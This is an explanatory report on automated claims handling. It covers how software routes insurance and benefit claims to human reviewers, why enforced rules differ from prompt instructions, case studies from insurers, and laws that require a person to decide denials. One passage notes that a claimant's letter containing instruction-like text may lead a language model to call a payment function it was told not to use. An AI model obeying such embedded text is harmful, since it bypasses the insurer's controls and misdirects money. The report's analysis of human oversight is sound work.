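# Human review in automated claims handling and what resolution rates measure

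## How automated claims handling works and where people come in

Claims handling means establishing whether a request for payment is valid, working out how much the insurer or agency owes, and paying it. A claim may come from a policyholder whose kitchen has flooded or from a citizen applying for a benefit provided by law. For most of the history of insurance, a member of staff called a claims handler (in the United States, often an "adjuster") read the file and decided. Software now does part of that work, and it handles some simple claims entirely. Insurers use the term "straight-through processing" when a claim goes from report to payment or closure with no human step.

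When software finishes some claims and staff finish others, the step that sorts them is called routing. Sending a case to a person is called a referral. Customer service departments sort their work in the same way, so "case" covers requests such as a disputed bill or a change of address as well as claims.

The software comes in two broad kinds. A rule engine applies prewritten rules, such as "pay the claim if the policy is in force and the amount is under $2,000." A language model, a program trained on large quantities of text to interpret and produce language, can extract facts from a rambling description or a scanned invoice. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as complements. Rules work well once the relevant facts are known, and language models help when those facts are buried in messy text.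 The paper's experiment concerned underwriting, the decision whether to insure someone, but the same division of work occurs in claims handling.

### One small claim from report to appeal

Suppose a dishwasher hose bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. Repairs will cost $1,800, and the policy has a $500 excess (a deductible in the US), which is the part of a loss the policyholder pays. If the claim is handled correctly, the insurer pays $1,300.

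A claim starts with the first notice of loss, when the policyholder reports what happened. On an ordinary web form, the software checks whether the policy number exists and whether the date of the leak falls inside the period of cover. Newer products let people describe the loss in their own words. Duck Creek (2026), a seller of insurance software, announced one in September that uses agents, which are language models that can call other programs and choose their next step. According to the company, the agents pick follow-up questions, verify cover, compare the story with the submitted images and flag exceptions for staff. The product is in early access, and the press release contains no evidence of how well it works. A person may take over the call at this stage, perhaps because the caller is upset or the water has also reached the flat below.

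Software often triages the new claim at this stage too, sorting it by type and likely severity and routing it to a queue. This practice is older than the current language models. *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2023) reports that 44 of the 194 American home insurers surveyed by state regulators used machine learning for triage.

The next step is to check coverage. A typical home policy covers a sudden escape of water but not a slow leak that rotted the boards over a year. The system can look up whether the policyholder has paid the premium, but deciding whether the leak was sudden requires judging the plumber's note, the photographs and the claimant's account. A language model may draft an answer from these, and a handler may call the plumber.

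Assessing the loss means estimating its cost. Software can read the repair quote and compare it with usual prices, and a person can visit the house or negotiate with the builder. European insurers have put much of their effort into document reading. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers and found that 64% of the reported uses of generative AI were back-office uses, such as tools that extract data from invoices, audio recordings or medical reports. Most of the insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

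Insurers have been slower to use models to determine settlement amounts. In the American home survey, 36 companies used models to evaluate images of damage, but only two used them to determine the settlement. In a parallel survey of car insurers, 50 companies used models for the settlement amount, although the NAIC, the American state regulators' association, found that these models tended to assist a person's decision rather than replace it. Some systems use a language model only for a single early task. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained one on past warranty claims to propose a corrective action based on a complaint and its cause, so that an adjuster could decide faster. The proposal was nearly identical to the action on record in about 80% of the evaluated cases. This measures agreement with the company's past repairs, which were usually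 but not always the right ones.

Fraud screening normally runs alongside these steps. A model scores the claim for warning signs, such as a policy bought last week or a photograph that appears in another file, and a high score sends it to an investigator. Both American surveys found that insurers used fraud models mostly to refer claims for further investigation, so a fraud score usually routes a claim rather than deciding it. PYMNTS reported that a tool from the reinsurer Swiss Re generated over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, but that figure does not show how many of the claims were fraudulent.

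Once the cover, amount and fraud score are known, the kitchen floor claim is simple enough for a rule to decide. It is covered, under the limit and free of warning signs, so it is approved. If the file went to a handler instead, they could approve it, change the sum, ask for more evidence, or make an adverse decision (a denial, reduction or termination). After an approval, the software subtracts the excess and transfers $1,300. Staff may still have to release larger sums.

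Some policies are designed to skip most of these steps. Under parametric travel cover, the insurer pays a sum once a measured event passes a set level, for example when a flight is more than three hours late, and the traveller doesn't have to file a claim. IT-Online's *AI will see travel insurance the first sector to fully automate* (2026) cites this as a working commercial example of payment without human intervention, but the analyst it quotes expects motor claims with bodily injury to keep needing loss adjusters. The flight delay claim is easy to automate because there is nothing to assess, while the kitchen floor claim is a little harder to automate and a back injury claim is harder still.

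If the insurer refuses or underpays, the policyholder can object, first to the insurer and then usually to an outside body such as an ombudsman or a court. Software also supports this work. *FY25 tech milestones*, from the Australian insurer Suncorp, lists trials of tools that summarise a claim's history for the staff who resolve complaints.

### Agents inside a fixed workflow

Kranthi Nekkalapu, who runs Suncorp's AI practice, gave an unusually concrete description of the company's design at a conference in San Francisco in June 2026. iTnews reported the details in *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process*. Suncorp maps the whole claims process in BPMN, a standard flowchart notation for business processes, and runs it with automation software from UiPath. The stages stay in the same order, but an AI agent, a group of agents or another workflow can now perform tasks within them.

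Two agents handle first notice of loss. One captures and validates the report, and the other classifies and routes it. A group of agents checks coverage, and others dispatch a repairer and calculate the settlement. Nekkalapu expected a first set of about five agents to enter production by the end of that month and said Suncorp had not automated the process from end to end. Voice agents were already taking the initial report in some cases and passing it to a person when it became more complex. He did not explain what makes a claim too complex, which matters because the test could be a list of conditions or the model's own judgement.

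Deciding whether a policy covers a loss is the ambitious part of automating claims. Nekkalapu gave the example of a storm that fells a tree onto a retaining wall, which breaks a pipe, which floods a garage and ruins the carpets. The cause of loss could be the storm, the impact or the water, and the cover depends on which. He said that Suncorp's workflow makes such decisions with 99% accuracy. This is the company's own figure, and it comes without a description of the test or a split between claims wrongly accepted and claims wrongly refused. If accuracy was measured against handlers' past decisions, repeating their mistakes would have counted as correct.

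Suncorp wants people to review claims that an agent would reject, and this review may be mandatory for all of them. Nekkalapu called it a "human gate" and described no equivalent for approvals. The design treats wrongful rejections differently from wrongful approvals, and there are good reasons for doing so.

### When the person acts

At Suncorp's review step, a person decides before the outcome takes effect. The claimant has not yet received a refusal, so if the reviewer disagrees with the software, the only harm is the delay. Most people imagine this kind of review when a company says that humans remain involved.

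Human review could also mean checking a sample of finished claims. By then the insurer has already paid or denied the claim, so the check helps an individual claimant only if the insurer reopens the file. But checking a random sample of automatic decisions lets the insurer estimate how often the software makes mistakes, including on claims nobody complained about. Suncorp's monitoring platform, which records what each agent did, would make such checks easier, though a person would still have to review the decisions.

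A person may instead reconsider the claim when the claimant objects. This reviewer hears the claimant's side, often for the first time, but sees only the claims that people dispute. If a policyholder believes the insurer's letter, or has no energy for a dispute over $1,300, the claim doesn't reach this reviewer.

The three roles cover different claims. Some reviewers decide claims that the system routes to them before a decision goes out, some check a random sample, and others reconsider claims when claimants appeal. An insurer can therefore have a busy appeals team but nobody reviewing denials before they go out. EIOPA's report that European insurers maintain strong human oversight could describe any of these arrangements.

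### Three ways for routing to go wrong

The software may pay when it should not have, perhaps because the leak was a slow one, or it may pay too much, such as $1,800 because it did not deduct the excess. The insurer bears this cost first, and its other customers bear some of it later through premiums. If a payment is too small, the claimant bears the loss. Staff make such mistakes too. Hollard, another Australian insurer, piloted a tool that summarises claim files. iTnews' *Hollard Insurance pilots AI in claims division* reports that the tool found cases where an excess had potentially been left out and others where a customer had wrongly paid one.

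When software wrongly denies a claim, the claimant is left without money for repairs and has to find out that the denial was a mistake. To the insurer, the same error looks like a saving. An auditor can find an overpayment in the accounts, but a wrongful denial may go unnoticed unless the claimant objects or someone checks a sample of denials. This is the best argument for a gate like Suncorp's, and it holds even if the software makes errors no more often when denying claims than when paying them.

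The remaining error is a needless referral, where a person spends twenty minutes on a claim that the software would have settled correctly. The insurer pays for that time, and the claimant and everyone behind them in the queue wait longer. Claimants dislike waiting. In an American survey by the research firm J.D. Power, satisfaction with digital claims tools fell 8 points on a 1,000-point scale among drivers whose cars were beyond repair. CollisionWeek's *Digital Claims Satisfaction Rises, but Total-Loss Claimants Fall Behind* (2026) reports that the firm attributed the drop partly to slow responses. The survey does not show how many of those waits came from referrals, needless or otherwise. In the public sector, Services Australia (2026), the agency that pays most Australian benefits, is keeping about 3,000 additional staff to maintain its claims processing.

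Referring more claims to a human handler reduces the number of wrong automatic decisions but adds needless referrals. The handler may also make the same mistake as the software, in which case the claimant waits longer without getting a better decision.

### Benefit agencies and customer service

A benefit agency follows nearly the same steps, but checks entitlement under a statute instead of cover under a policy. The scale can be much larger. Services Australia's *Automation and AI Strategy 2025-27* (2025) reports 468.5 million claims for 2023-24. The agency runs some 600 automated processes, ranging from end-to-end processing to simple information retrieval, and about 95% of them are rules-based according to iTnews' *Services Australia refines public data to guide external AI use*. Services Australia's *Automation and Artificial Intelligence (AI) use* says that automation processes some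 basic claims with predictable outcomes, while its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* says that the agency does not use AI to process claims. Both can be true if written rules decide the basic claims, so the absence of AI does not mean that a person decides every claim.

Errors affect people a little differently in public benefits. Taxpayers fund a wrong payment, though the agency may later demand the money back from someone who has already spent it on rent. A wrong denial can stop a household's only income.

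Customer service departments also route cases, and insurers are buying tools to do this. iTnews' *IAG turns to OpenAI Presence for faster disaster claims response* describes a platform on which a voice agent handles one defined task and transfers the caller to a person when a case falls outside it. IAG, an Australian insurer, hopes voice agents can take simple claims by phone so that its specialists can reach disaster victims sooner. In July 2026 it was still designing the system. OpenAI, which sells the platform, claims that it resolves 75% of issues without human help in OpenAI's own English-language phone support.

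That percentage is a resolution rate, the reported share of cases that software closed without staff, and companies do not agree on what "resolved" means. A customer can close a chat window, satisfied or fed up, without anyone having decided anything. This is called containment, which means the case ended without reaching a person, whether or not the problem was solved. A claim normally needs a recorded decision to pay or refuse, so a claimant who is refused has a decision to contest. But if a claimant gives up halfway through a conversation with a voice agent, there may be no decision either.

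Insurers now run both kinds of system side by side. By August 2026, Suncorp had 15 conversational assistants that handled more than 3 million customer interactions a year, according to iTnews' *Suncorp drives AI more deeply into insurance processes*. That figure doesn't show how the interactions ended. For any such system, it helps to know what sends a case to a person and what the resolution rate shows about the cases that never reached one.

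## Routing by fixed rules

A fixed rule routes a case according to a fact about it, such as the amount claimed, or the kind of decision, such as a refusal. Program code or system permissions enforce the route regardless of the model's assessment of the case or its stated confidence.

Suppose an insurer requires a handler to decide every claim above $2,000. The software still decides the $1,800 kitchen floor claim, but a $2,400 floor claim goes to a handler, even if the model interpreted the plumber's note correctly and would have paid the right amount.

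A fixed rule must depend on facts about the claim, and the software must enforce it. Code that refers any claim for which the model's certainty falls below 90% doesn't meet the first requirement, because the certainty figure comes from the model. If the model wrongly reports high certainty, the claim won't be referred. A manual that says "staff decide large claims" does use a fact about the claim, but it isn't a fixed rule if the software can still pay those claims.

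### What the rules can depend on

The simplest rules exclude a type of claim from automated handling. New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), the public body that covers people injured in accidents, checks each claim form for flags that mark special types. Dental claims and injuries from medical treatment, for example, go to particular teams, according to ACC's *Claims approval technical summary*. A private insurer could likewise exclude all bodily injury claims, regardless of how complicated the injury is.

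Money limits are just as easy to write. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, describe a prototype that sends an application to a person if the property at one location is worth more than $10 million. They call this a hard stop, a condition that ends automatic processing however good the rest of the file looks. The prototype also has hard stops for wood-framed buildings of more than three storeys and for fleets of more than 20 vehicles.

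Other rules depend on which decision the software is about to make. ACC's system can accept a claim or pass it to a member of staff, but only staff can decline one, according to ACC's *Claims approval privacy impact assessment*. An automatic cover decision at ACC can therefore be wrong only by accepting a claim that a person should have refused. Suncorp's review step for rejections has a similar purpose.

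If a rule requires human review only for outright refusals, the software could pay $400 for a kitchen floor instead of $1,300 without a handler seeing the file. To protect claimants, the rule has to cover reductions and terminations as well. It also needs a time limit, because software that cannot refuse a claim on its own might keep asking for documents until the claimant gives up.

A promise that AI will never reject a claim is weaker than ACC's rule that a person must do it, because the promise still allows software to reject claims by fixed rules. In 2021 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it had never let AI reject claims and never would, saying that AI is non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs, and that it has shown bias across communities. But according to the company's stock market filing, quoted in Input's *Lemonade swears it totally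 isnt using AI for phrenology*, its bot paid or declined about a third of claims "without human intervention". Both statements can be true if prewritten rules decline the claims, although Input concluded that they could not. A Lemonade spokesperson quoted in Mind Matters (2021) gave this explanation, saying that the company would let its chatbot reject a claim "based on rules".

Some insurers require a person to approve every payment, however small. The chief technology officer of Crawford, a claims management company, explains the reasoning in Insurance Business' *Crawford CTO warns AI could weaken insurance talent pipelines*. He wants to automate the administrative tasks around key decisions and leave the decisions to people.

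The strongest way to enforce sign-off is to give the agents no access to the payment function. For the kitchen floor claim, developers might give an agent functions for reading the policy, looking up repair prices and saving a recommendation. If only a handler's account can release money, an agent's mistaken recommendation to pay $13,000 leads to a payment only if the handler accepts it.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a fixed rule

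Developers also steer a language model through its prompt, the text it receives along with the case. They might include an instruction to "refer difficult cases", which differs from a fixed rule because the model has to decide which cases are difficult. If the model mistakes a slow leak for a burst hose, it treats the claim as easy and pays it without a referral, even though that mistake is the reason the claim needed one.

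A more exact instruction, such as "refer every claim above $2,000", removes the vagueness but doesn't enforce the limit. The model will probably comply most of the time, but its output depends on its entire input. A long file, an odd invoice or a sentence in the claimant's letter that reads like an instruction may lead it to call the payment function anyway, and if the function accepts the call, the insurer pays the claim.

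A developer would turn the instruction into a fixed rule by putting the check inside the payment function. The function compares the amount with $2,000 and returns an error unless a handler has approved the claim. Even if the model misreads the file, ignores its prompt or reports complete certainty, the payment won't go out without that approval.

Prompt instructions are still useful because a model may refer a case over a worrying detail that no rule mentions. But an insurer that relies on the prompt alone can promise only that the model usually refers such cases, and would need to test how often.

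### Project Nemo

Allianz, the German insurance group, launched Project Nemo in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power, which standard home contents policies typically cover. These claims are small and simple, but they arrive in large numbers when staff are busy with claims for ruined houses. A manager at the group's technology company says the food claims could take four days or more because claims teams were concentrating on the complex cases.

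Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, published in November 2025, follows an imaginary customer called Laura. A 20-hour power cut in Adelaide has spoiled AUD 250 worth of her food, and she files a claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent oversees data security. A coverage agent verifies that her policy covers the loss, a weather agent confirms that a matching weather event occurred, and a fraud agent looks for warning signs. A payout agent works out the sum and reports it to the planner. An audit agent then reviews the process and summarizes the other agents' decisions for a member of staff, who decides on the payment.

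The agents take less than five minutes to get Laura's claim to human review. Allianz reports that total processing and settlement time fell by 80%, from several days to one day or a few hours. Most of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for the reviewer and the payment. Because a person must sign off on every claim, the wait for review after a storm may be hours rather than minutes.

The 80% figure is uncertain because accounts of it differ. In November a group executive said the company was already achieving it. Allianz Australia (2026), announcing an industry award the following April, wrote that the system had been piloted and "has the potential" to cut average times by around 80%. The starting point also varies. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, from March 2026, reports a fall from around seven days to less than one for claims under AUD 500, which would be a cut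 of more than 85%. None of these accounts includes the number of claims or an error rate. They support the conclusion that simple claims moved faster, but don't show whether the decisions were better or worse.

The rule seemed clear in November, when the group's services arm stated, "By design, payout decisions are never automated." Agents make recommendations, and a claims professional takes responsibility for the result. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also reported that a human makes the final payout decision.

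The March account instead emphasizes that "potential rejections are escalated to experienced claims handlers", that employees are trained in how to challenge the AI's recommendations, and that managers use dashboards to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. It doesn't say that a person approves each payment.

The two statements are consistent if a member of staff still decides every claim and those that the agents would reject go to somebody more experienced. The March account does not withdraw the earlier statement. But its wording would also fit a system that pays approved claims automatically and sends only the refusals to staff. In that system, no person would see a wrongful payment before it went out. This might be a sensible trade for spoiled food, since the sums are small and claimants would get their money sooner, but it would be a different rule from the one Allianz announced.

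Allianz's use of "human in the loop" doesn't settle the matter, because the meaning has changed. In November it meant that professionals review and confirm outcomes. In the January 2026 announcement reproduced in City AM's *Allianz and Anthropic Forge Global Partnership to Advance Responsible AI in Insurance*, it meant that employees take over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". By March it meant that designated people monitor the system and can intervene. Allianz's *The Top 10 Questions and Answers*, also from March, says both that employees review critical cases and that they remain the final decision-makers. That document covers the whole group, including German pet insurance, where Allianz pays some claims without human involvement, so it doesn't show what happens to Laura's claim.

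Allianz also does not explain whether software permissions stop the agents from paying or staff simply follow a procedure, or whether "potential rejections" include reduced payments. It is unclear whether AUD 500 is a routing limit. The November account calls it a threshold, but the March account says that 95% of claims ask for AUD 500 at most, which describes the usual size of a claim and may not be a routing rule.

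### A hard stop at work: scenario CA-S06

Singh and Bhowmick's prototype shows the mechanism in more detail than any of the insurers' accounts. It handles applications for commercial property and vehicle insurance. This is underwriting rather than claims handling, but a claims system could use the same kind of routing.

In scenario CA-S06, a fictional Chicago courier firm wants to insure three vans. Its main driver has a drink-driving offence from 2021, a reckless driving offence from 2022 and an at-fault accident from 2023. One agent cleans up the application and another extracts the facts from it, including a count of three major violations. Three more agents then rate the vehicles and the business as medium risks and put the driver in the "decline" band. Another agent combines the ratings.

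None of those ratings determines the route. A few lines of ordinary program code compare the number of violations with a rule that stops any application whose driver has two or more in three years. Three is more than two, so the check returns "fail", and a second piece of code sends every failed application to a person. The agents that would analyse the cover and set a price never run. If the risk agents had rated the driver as perfectly safe, the file would still have gone to the underwriter. (A language model did extract the number three, so an error there could still mislead the rule.)

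The underwriter receives a package with the broken rule, the evidence, a log of each step and a recommendation to decline. The run took 197.5 seconds, compared with an estimated 35 to 45 minutes by hand.

Singh and Bhowmick tested the prototype on 20 scenarios and compared it with two simpler systems. One gave the whole application to the language model Claude Sonnet in a single prompt. The other ran the agents in sequence and checked the rules only at the end. The table shows how many scenarios each system decided correctly.

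| Type of scenario | Single prompt | Sequence, rules checked last | Prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning that does not stop the file | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Low confidence, should go to a person | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The single prompt failed on only one of the hard stops, CA-S06. It quoted the courier firm a $5,200 premium without mentioning the drink-driving offence, which was buried in free text. Leaving a referral to the model's reading of a file risks this kind of omission. The sequential system caught the violation, but only after pricing the policy. Checking the rule earlier saved work in that case but didn't change who got insured.

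The prototype's score of six out of six on hard stops is a weaker result than it sounds, because a system that stopped every application would score the same. The sequential system also got all six right, but it got everything else wrong. The prototype beat the single prompt by only one scenario on hard stops and did slightly worse overall. It also used a smaller model for the softer judgements, so the overall comparison tests the models as well as the designs. One expert set the correct answers, the applications were invented, and the outside databases were stand-ins that returned random data. The experiment does show consistency on hard stops, where the results were the same on every run. Results on the warnings and low-confidence scenarios varied.

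### The case for fixed rules, and its limits

The main appeal of fixed rules is consistency. Two claims with the same recorded facts take the same route, so an insurer can tell staff and customers in advance which cases a person will decide. Where a law requires a human decision, a rule that reserves the decision for staff is also the most direct way to comply.

Fixed rules are also easy to audit. To test the $2,000 limit, an auditor can search the payment records for larger claims paid without a handler's approval, each of which is a fault. If the rule were "refer difficult cases", the auditor would have to read the files and argue about which ones were difficult. However, a clean audit shows only that a handler approved the payments over the limit, not that the handler read the files carefully.

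A dollar limit also limits the loss from a single mistake, such as a misread invoice, because the model cannot pay more than $2,000 without a person's approval. But software can repeat the same mistake thousands of times. If it pays 10,000 claims the day after a storm, the worst possible loss is $20 million. An insurer can add a second rule that requires a person to release further payments once the day's total reaches $1 million. However, this rule will take effect mostly after disasters, when handlers have the least time and claimants most need the money.

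Referring easy cases to staff can take up a lot of their time and keep injured people waiting. Before ACC automated its decisions, staff handled around two million claims a year by hand. According to ACC's *Claims approval process*, about 96% of those, or 1.92 million, were straightforward and needed no further information. If each took a person five minutes (an assumption, since ACC gives no time per claim), the easy claims would take 160,000 hours of work a year.

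This is a strong argument against requiring sign-off on everything, but a weaker one against fixed rules in general. ACC kept people in charge of refusals and let the system accept straightforward claims, which it identifies with business rules and statistical models. The system now accepts most claims immediately. The rule about refusals requires much less human review than sign-off on everything because it applies only to claims that the system would not accept.

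Fixed rules are also coarse. A $2,050 claim for an obvious burst pipe goes to a handler, while a doubtful $1,950 claim for a slow leak does not. Dishonest claimants can learn the limit and ask for slightly less. An insurer can respond with random checks below the limit and finer conditions, perhaps a higher limit when an approved repairer has inspected the damage. But every added condition makes the rules harder to test. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, and some will route claims in ways nobody intended.

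The most serious weakness is that a rule covers only the hazards its author thought of. If the kitchen floor claimant mentions, near the end of a long message, that water is dripping through the light fittings in the flat below, the claim still passes every rule because it is under the limit, the policy covers it and the fraud score is low. The software then sends the claimant $1,300, even though the neighbour may be in danger.

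The insurer can add a rule about electrics once it learns of the case, but that only helps later claimants. It can also refer cases that look unusual or uncertain even though they break no rule. Singh and Bhowmick's prototype does this by giving each file a confidence score, meant to express how likely its output is to be correct, and sending any file that scores below 0.80 to a person. The prototype made the right decision in only two of the four scenarios designed to test this, so the score can't yet reliably make up for a missing rule.

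## Laws that require a person to decide

A company can change its own rule about which claims staff decide, as Allianz's differing accounts of Project Nemo suggest, unless a law requires a person to decide. American laws of this kind apply mainly to health insurance, and mainly to whether a treatment is medically necessary. None of the American laws below requires a person to decide the flooded kitchen claim before the insurer refuses it. European data protection law does cover that claim, but its exceptions give insurers a lot of latitude.

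The laws differ in which decisions they cover, who must make them, what that person must consider, and whether software may still approve a request without anyone looking at it.

Medical necessity means, roughly, that a treatment suits the patient's condition and meets accepted clinical standards. Health insurers check it through utilization review, which can take place before treatment (prior authorization), during it, or after the bill arrives. A patient who needs a knee scan may have to wait for the insurer to agree that the scan is necessary, and the insurer won't pay if it disagrees.

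### California's rule on medical necessity

California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025, and later laws elsewhere share much of its wording. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the law bars health insurers and their contractors from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine whether care is necessary. The law firm Proskauer, in *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, adds that the law covers managed care plans in Medi-Cal, the state's public health programme for people on low incomes, as long as this doesn't put federal funding at risk.

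The software must work from the patient's medical history, the circumstances the treating provider describes and the rest of the clinical record. It can't rely solely on data about a group. A tool that recommends 14 days in a rehabilitation clinic because people with a broken hip usually need that long breaks the rule if it ignores the patient's diabetes and earlier stroke. Insurers must also review the tool's performance periodically and let the department inspect the tool.

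The law is less clear on whether approvals may stay automatic. Its ban on software covers denials, delays and modifications, but not approvals. However, it also reserves every determination of medical necessity for a clinician, and an approval can depend on one. The California State Assembly's *SB 1120*, an analysis of the bill, gives the stricter reading some support because it lists approving requests among clinicians' tasks in utilization review. The looser reading fits the law's purpose better, since patients rarely need protection from approvals. The department's guidance repeats both requirements without reconciling them. A cautious insurer could automate approvals only for treatments that need no finding of necessity, such as a scan that the policy always covers after a particular diagnosis.

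### Five more states

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed comparable laws in 2025. Colorado followed with *House Bill 26-1139* (2026), which the governor approved on June 2.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Decisions it restricts | Who decides, and on what basis | Automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | In force since July 2026 | Denials on medical necessity | The insurer's medical director, using independent medical judgement | Not restricted |
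| Maryland HB 820 | In force since October 2025 | Denials, delays and modifications of care | A health care provider; the tool must use the patient's own records | Not restricted |
| Nebraska LB 77 | In force since January 2026 | Denials, delays and modifications on medical necessity | A clinician; AI can't be the sole basis | Not restricted |
| Texas SB 815 | In force since September 2025 | Findings that care is unnecessary, inappropriate or experimental | A human reviewer; software may not make the finding even in part | Not restricted |
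| Colorado HB 26-1139 | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 | Denials on medical necessity | A competent licensed professional, who must approve the denial; someone must also check the plan's terms | AI may assist with "expedited approvals" |

The laws differ most in how much influence they allow the software. Suppose a tool recommends refusing the knee scan, and a physician reads the file and agrees. The refusal is lawful in Nebraska and Colorado because the tool was not the sole basis for it. Texas forbids an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", so whether the refusal is lawful there depends on whether a recommendation the physician follows counts as partly making the determination. Texas does let insurers use such software for administrative support and fraud detection.

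Arizona's law regulates the reviewer instead of the software. The medical director must individually review each denial and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This applies whether the denial started with a language model, a junior employee or a printed list of excluded treatments. Insurers therefore can't avoid the duty by arguing that their software isn't AI.

Colorado's health law takes its definition of an AI system from a subsection of the state code. Another act rewrites that subsection from January 1, 2027, the day the health law is due to take effect. The new version will define "automated decision-making technology" instead, and it will exclude some tools that people use solely to summarise or route information for human review. Courts will probably treat the two terms as equivalent, but an insurer may well argue that its summarising tool falls outside the law.

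### Medicare

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. Many members choose a private plan, called Medicare Advantage, instead of the government's own cover. Federal regulations require a physician or other professional with relevant expertise to review any medical necessity decision that the plan expects to be "partially or fully adverse", before the plan issues it. The plan must consider the member's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. The review is required only when the plan expects to refuse all or part of a request, so plans can still automate approvals.

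Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services began an experiment called WISeR. In Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, technology companies now use AI to screen requests for a few services that the agency considers prone to waste, including skin substitutes and some implanted nerve stimulators. A provider may skip the request, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. Software may support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any recommendation against payment.

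The agency pays these companies a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a reason to refuse. The clinician's role therefore matters more than it would at a company with no stake in the outcome, but it is also harder to trust because the same company hires the clinician.

### Florida's bill and Colorado's general law

Florida came close to requiring human decisions on ordinary insurance claims. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) would have required a "qualified human professional" to make any decision to deny all or part of a claim or reduce the payment. If software had helped process the claim, that person would have had to analyse the facts and the policy independently of the software and review the accuracy of its output. According to the House staff analysis, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), the duty would have applied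 to insurers, workers' compensation carriers and health maintenance organizations.

The insurer could still have paid the full $1,300 for the kitchen floor automatically, but only a person could have decided to pay less.

The House passed the bill by 108 votes to 0 on March 5, 2026, but it died in the Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, 2026). The Senate's version, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), died in another committee the same day. Neither bill, therefore, made human review of claim denials a legal requirement in Florida.

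Colorado has a general law on automated decisions, but it is not yet in force and will apply to few insurance claims. The state passed its first version in 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that the governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines human review more carefully than any other law here. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. They must also consider the available primary evidence, understand what the software's output is based on, and not default to that output. In the kitchen floor claim, the primary evidence would be the photographs and the plumber's note, so reading only the model's summary would not be enough.

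However, this review happens only after an adverse outcome, and only if the person asks. Software may make the original decision, even a refusal. The company owes the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state adopted detailed rules on November 19. A company that declines a review because of its cost must support that decision with specific evidence.

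The act covers claims adjudication but exempts most of the organizations that adjudicate claims. Insurers subject to an older Colorado statute, which prohibits unfair discrimination through algorithms and outside data, automatically count as complying. Health insurers that fall under the federal health privacy law are exempt from nearly all of the act. The act probably doesn't cover benefit agencies either. According to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law believes the act doesn't apply to state and local governments but encourages them to comply voluntarily.

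Enforcement may start late even for the companies still covered by the act. The AI company xAI has challenged the act in federal court. According to the law firm Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (November 27, 2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

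### What state regulators tested in 2026

State insurance regulators can examine an insurer's software without a new law on who decides claims. In March 2026 the NAIC began piloting its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires for insurers. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026) gives the planned period as March to September. Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026) lists the participating states, which include California, Colorado, Florida and Maryland.

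The first questionnaire covers how much the insurer uses AI, and the others cover its governance, the details of its high-risk systems and the data behind its models. The NAIC (2026) reports that states have used the tool to examine insurers' finances and conduct towards customers, and in more general inquiries. The tool doesn't require a person to make any decision, but insurers' answers could show a regulator whether software refuses claims on its own.

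During the questionnaire's design, the ACLI, a life insurers' trade group, wanted to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions autonomously. Minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that the regulators refused because such systems still influence the people who decide. If they had agreed, an insurer could have kept a system off the questionnaire by having a handler click "confirm" after each recommendation.

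The pilot has not produced a binding standard. *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (Coverager, July 2026) reported a plan to continue company surveys until September 30 and release a revised tool for comment that month.

### European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force across the European Union since 2018, covers far more claims than the American laws because it isn't limited to health or any other sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal to pay for a kitchen floor or the loss of a housing benefit could qualify.

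The exceptions to Article 22 are broad. An organization may automate a decision the article covers if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a national or EU law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The article doesn't require whoever intervenes to have a professional qualification or to consider specific evidence. It is stricter about sensitive data such as medical records, so an injury claim is harder to automate than a claim for a damaged floor.

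Article 22 doesn't distinguish approvals from refusals, but German law does. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act lifts the restriction for decisions under an insurance contract when the insurer grants the claimant's request. German insurers can therefore pay claims automatically without relying on consent. For public benefits, Germany's social code allows a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The agency must also take account of relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss.

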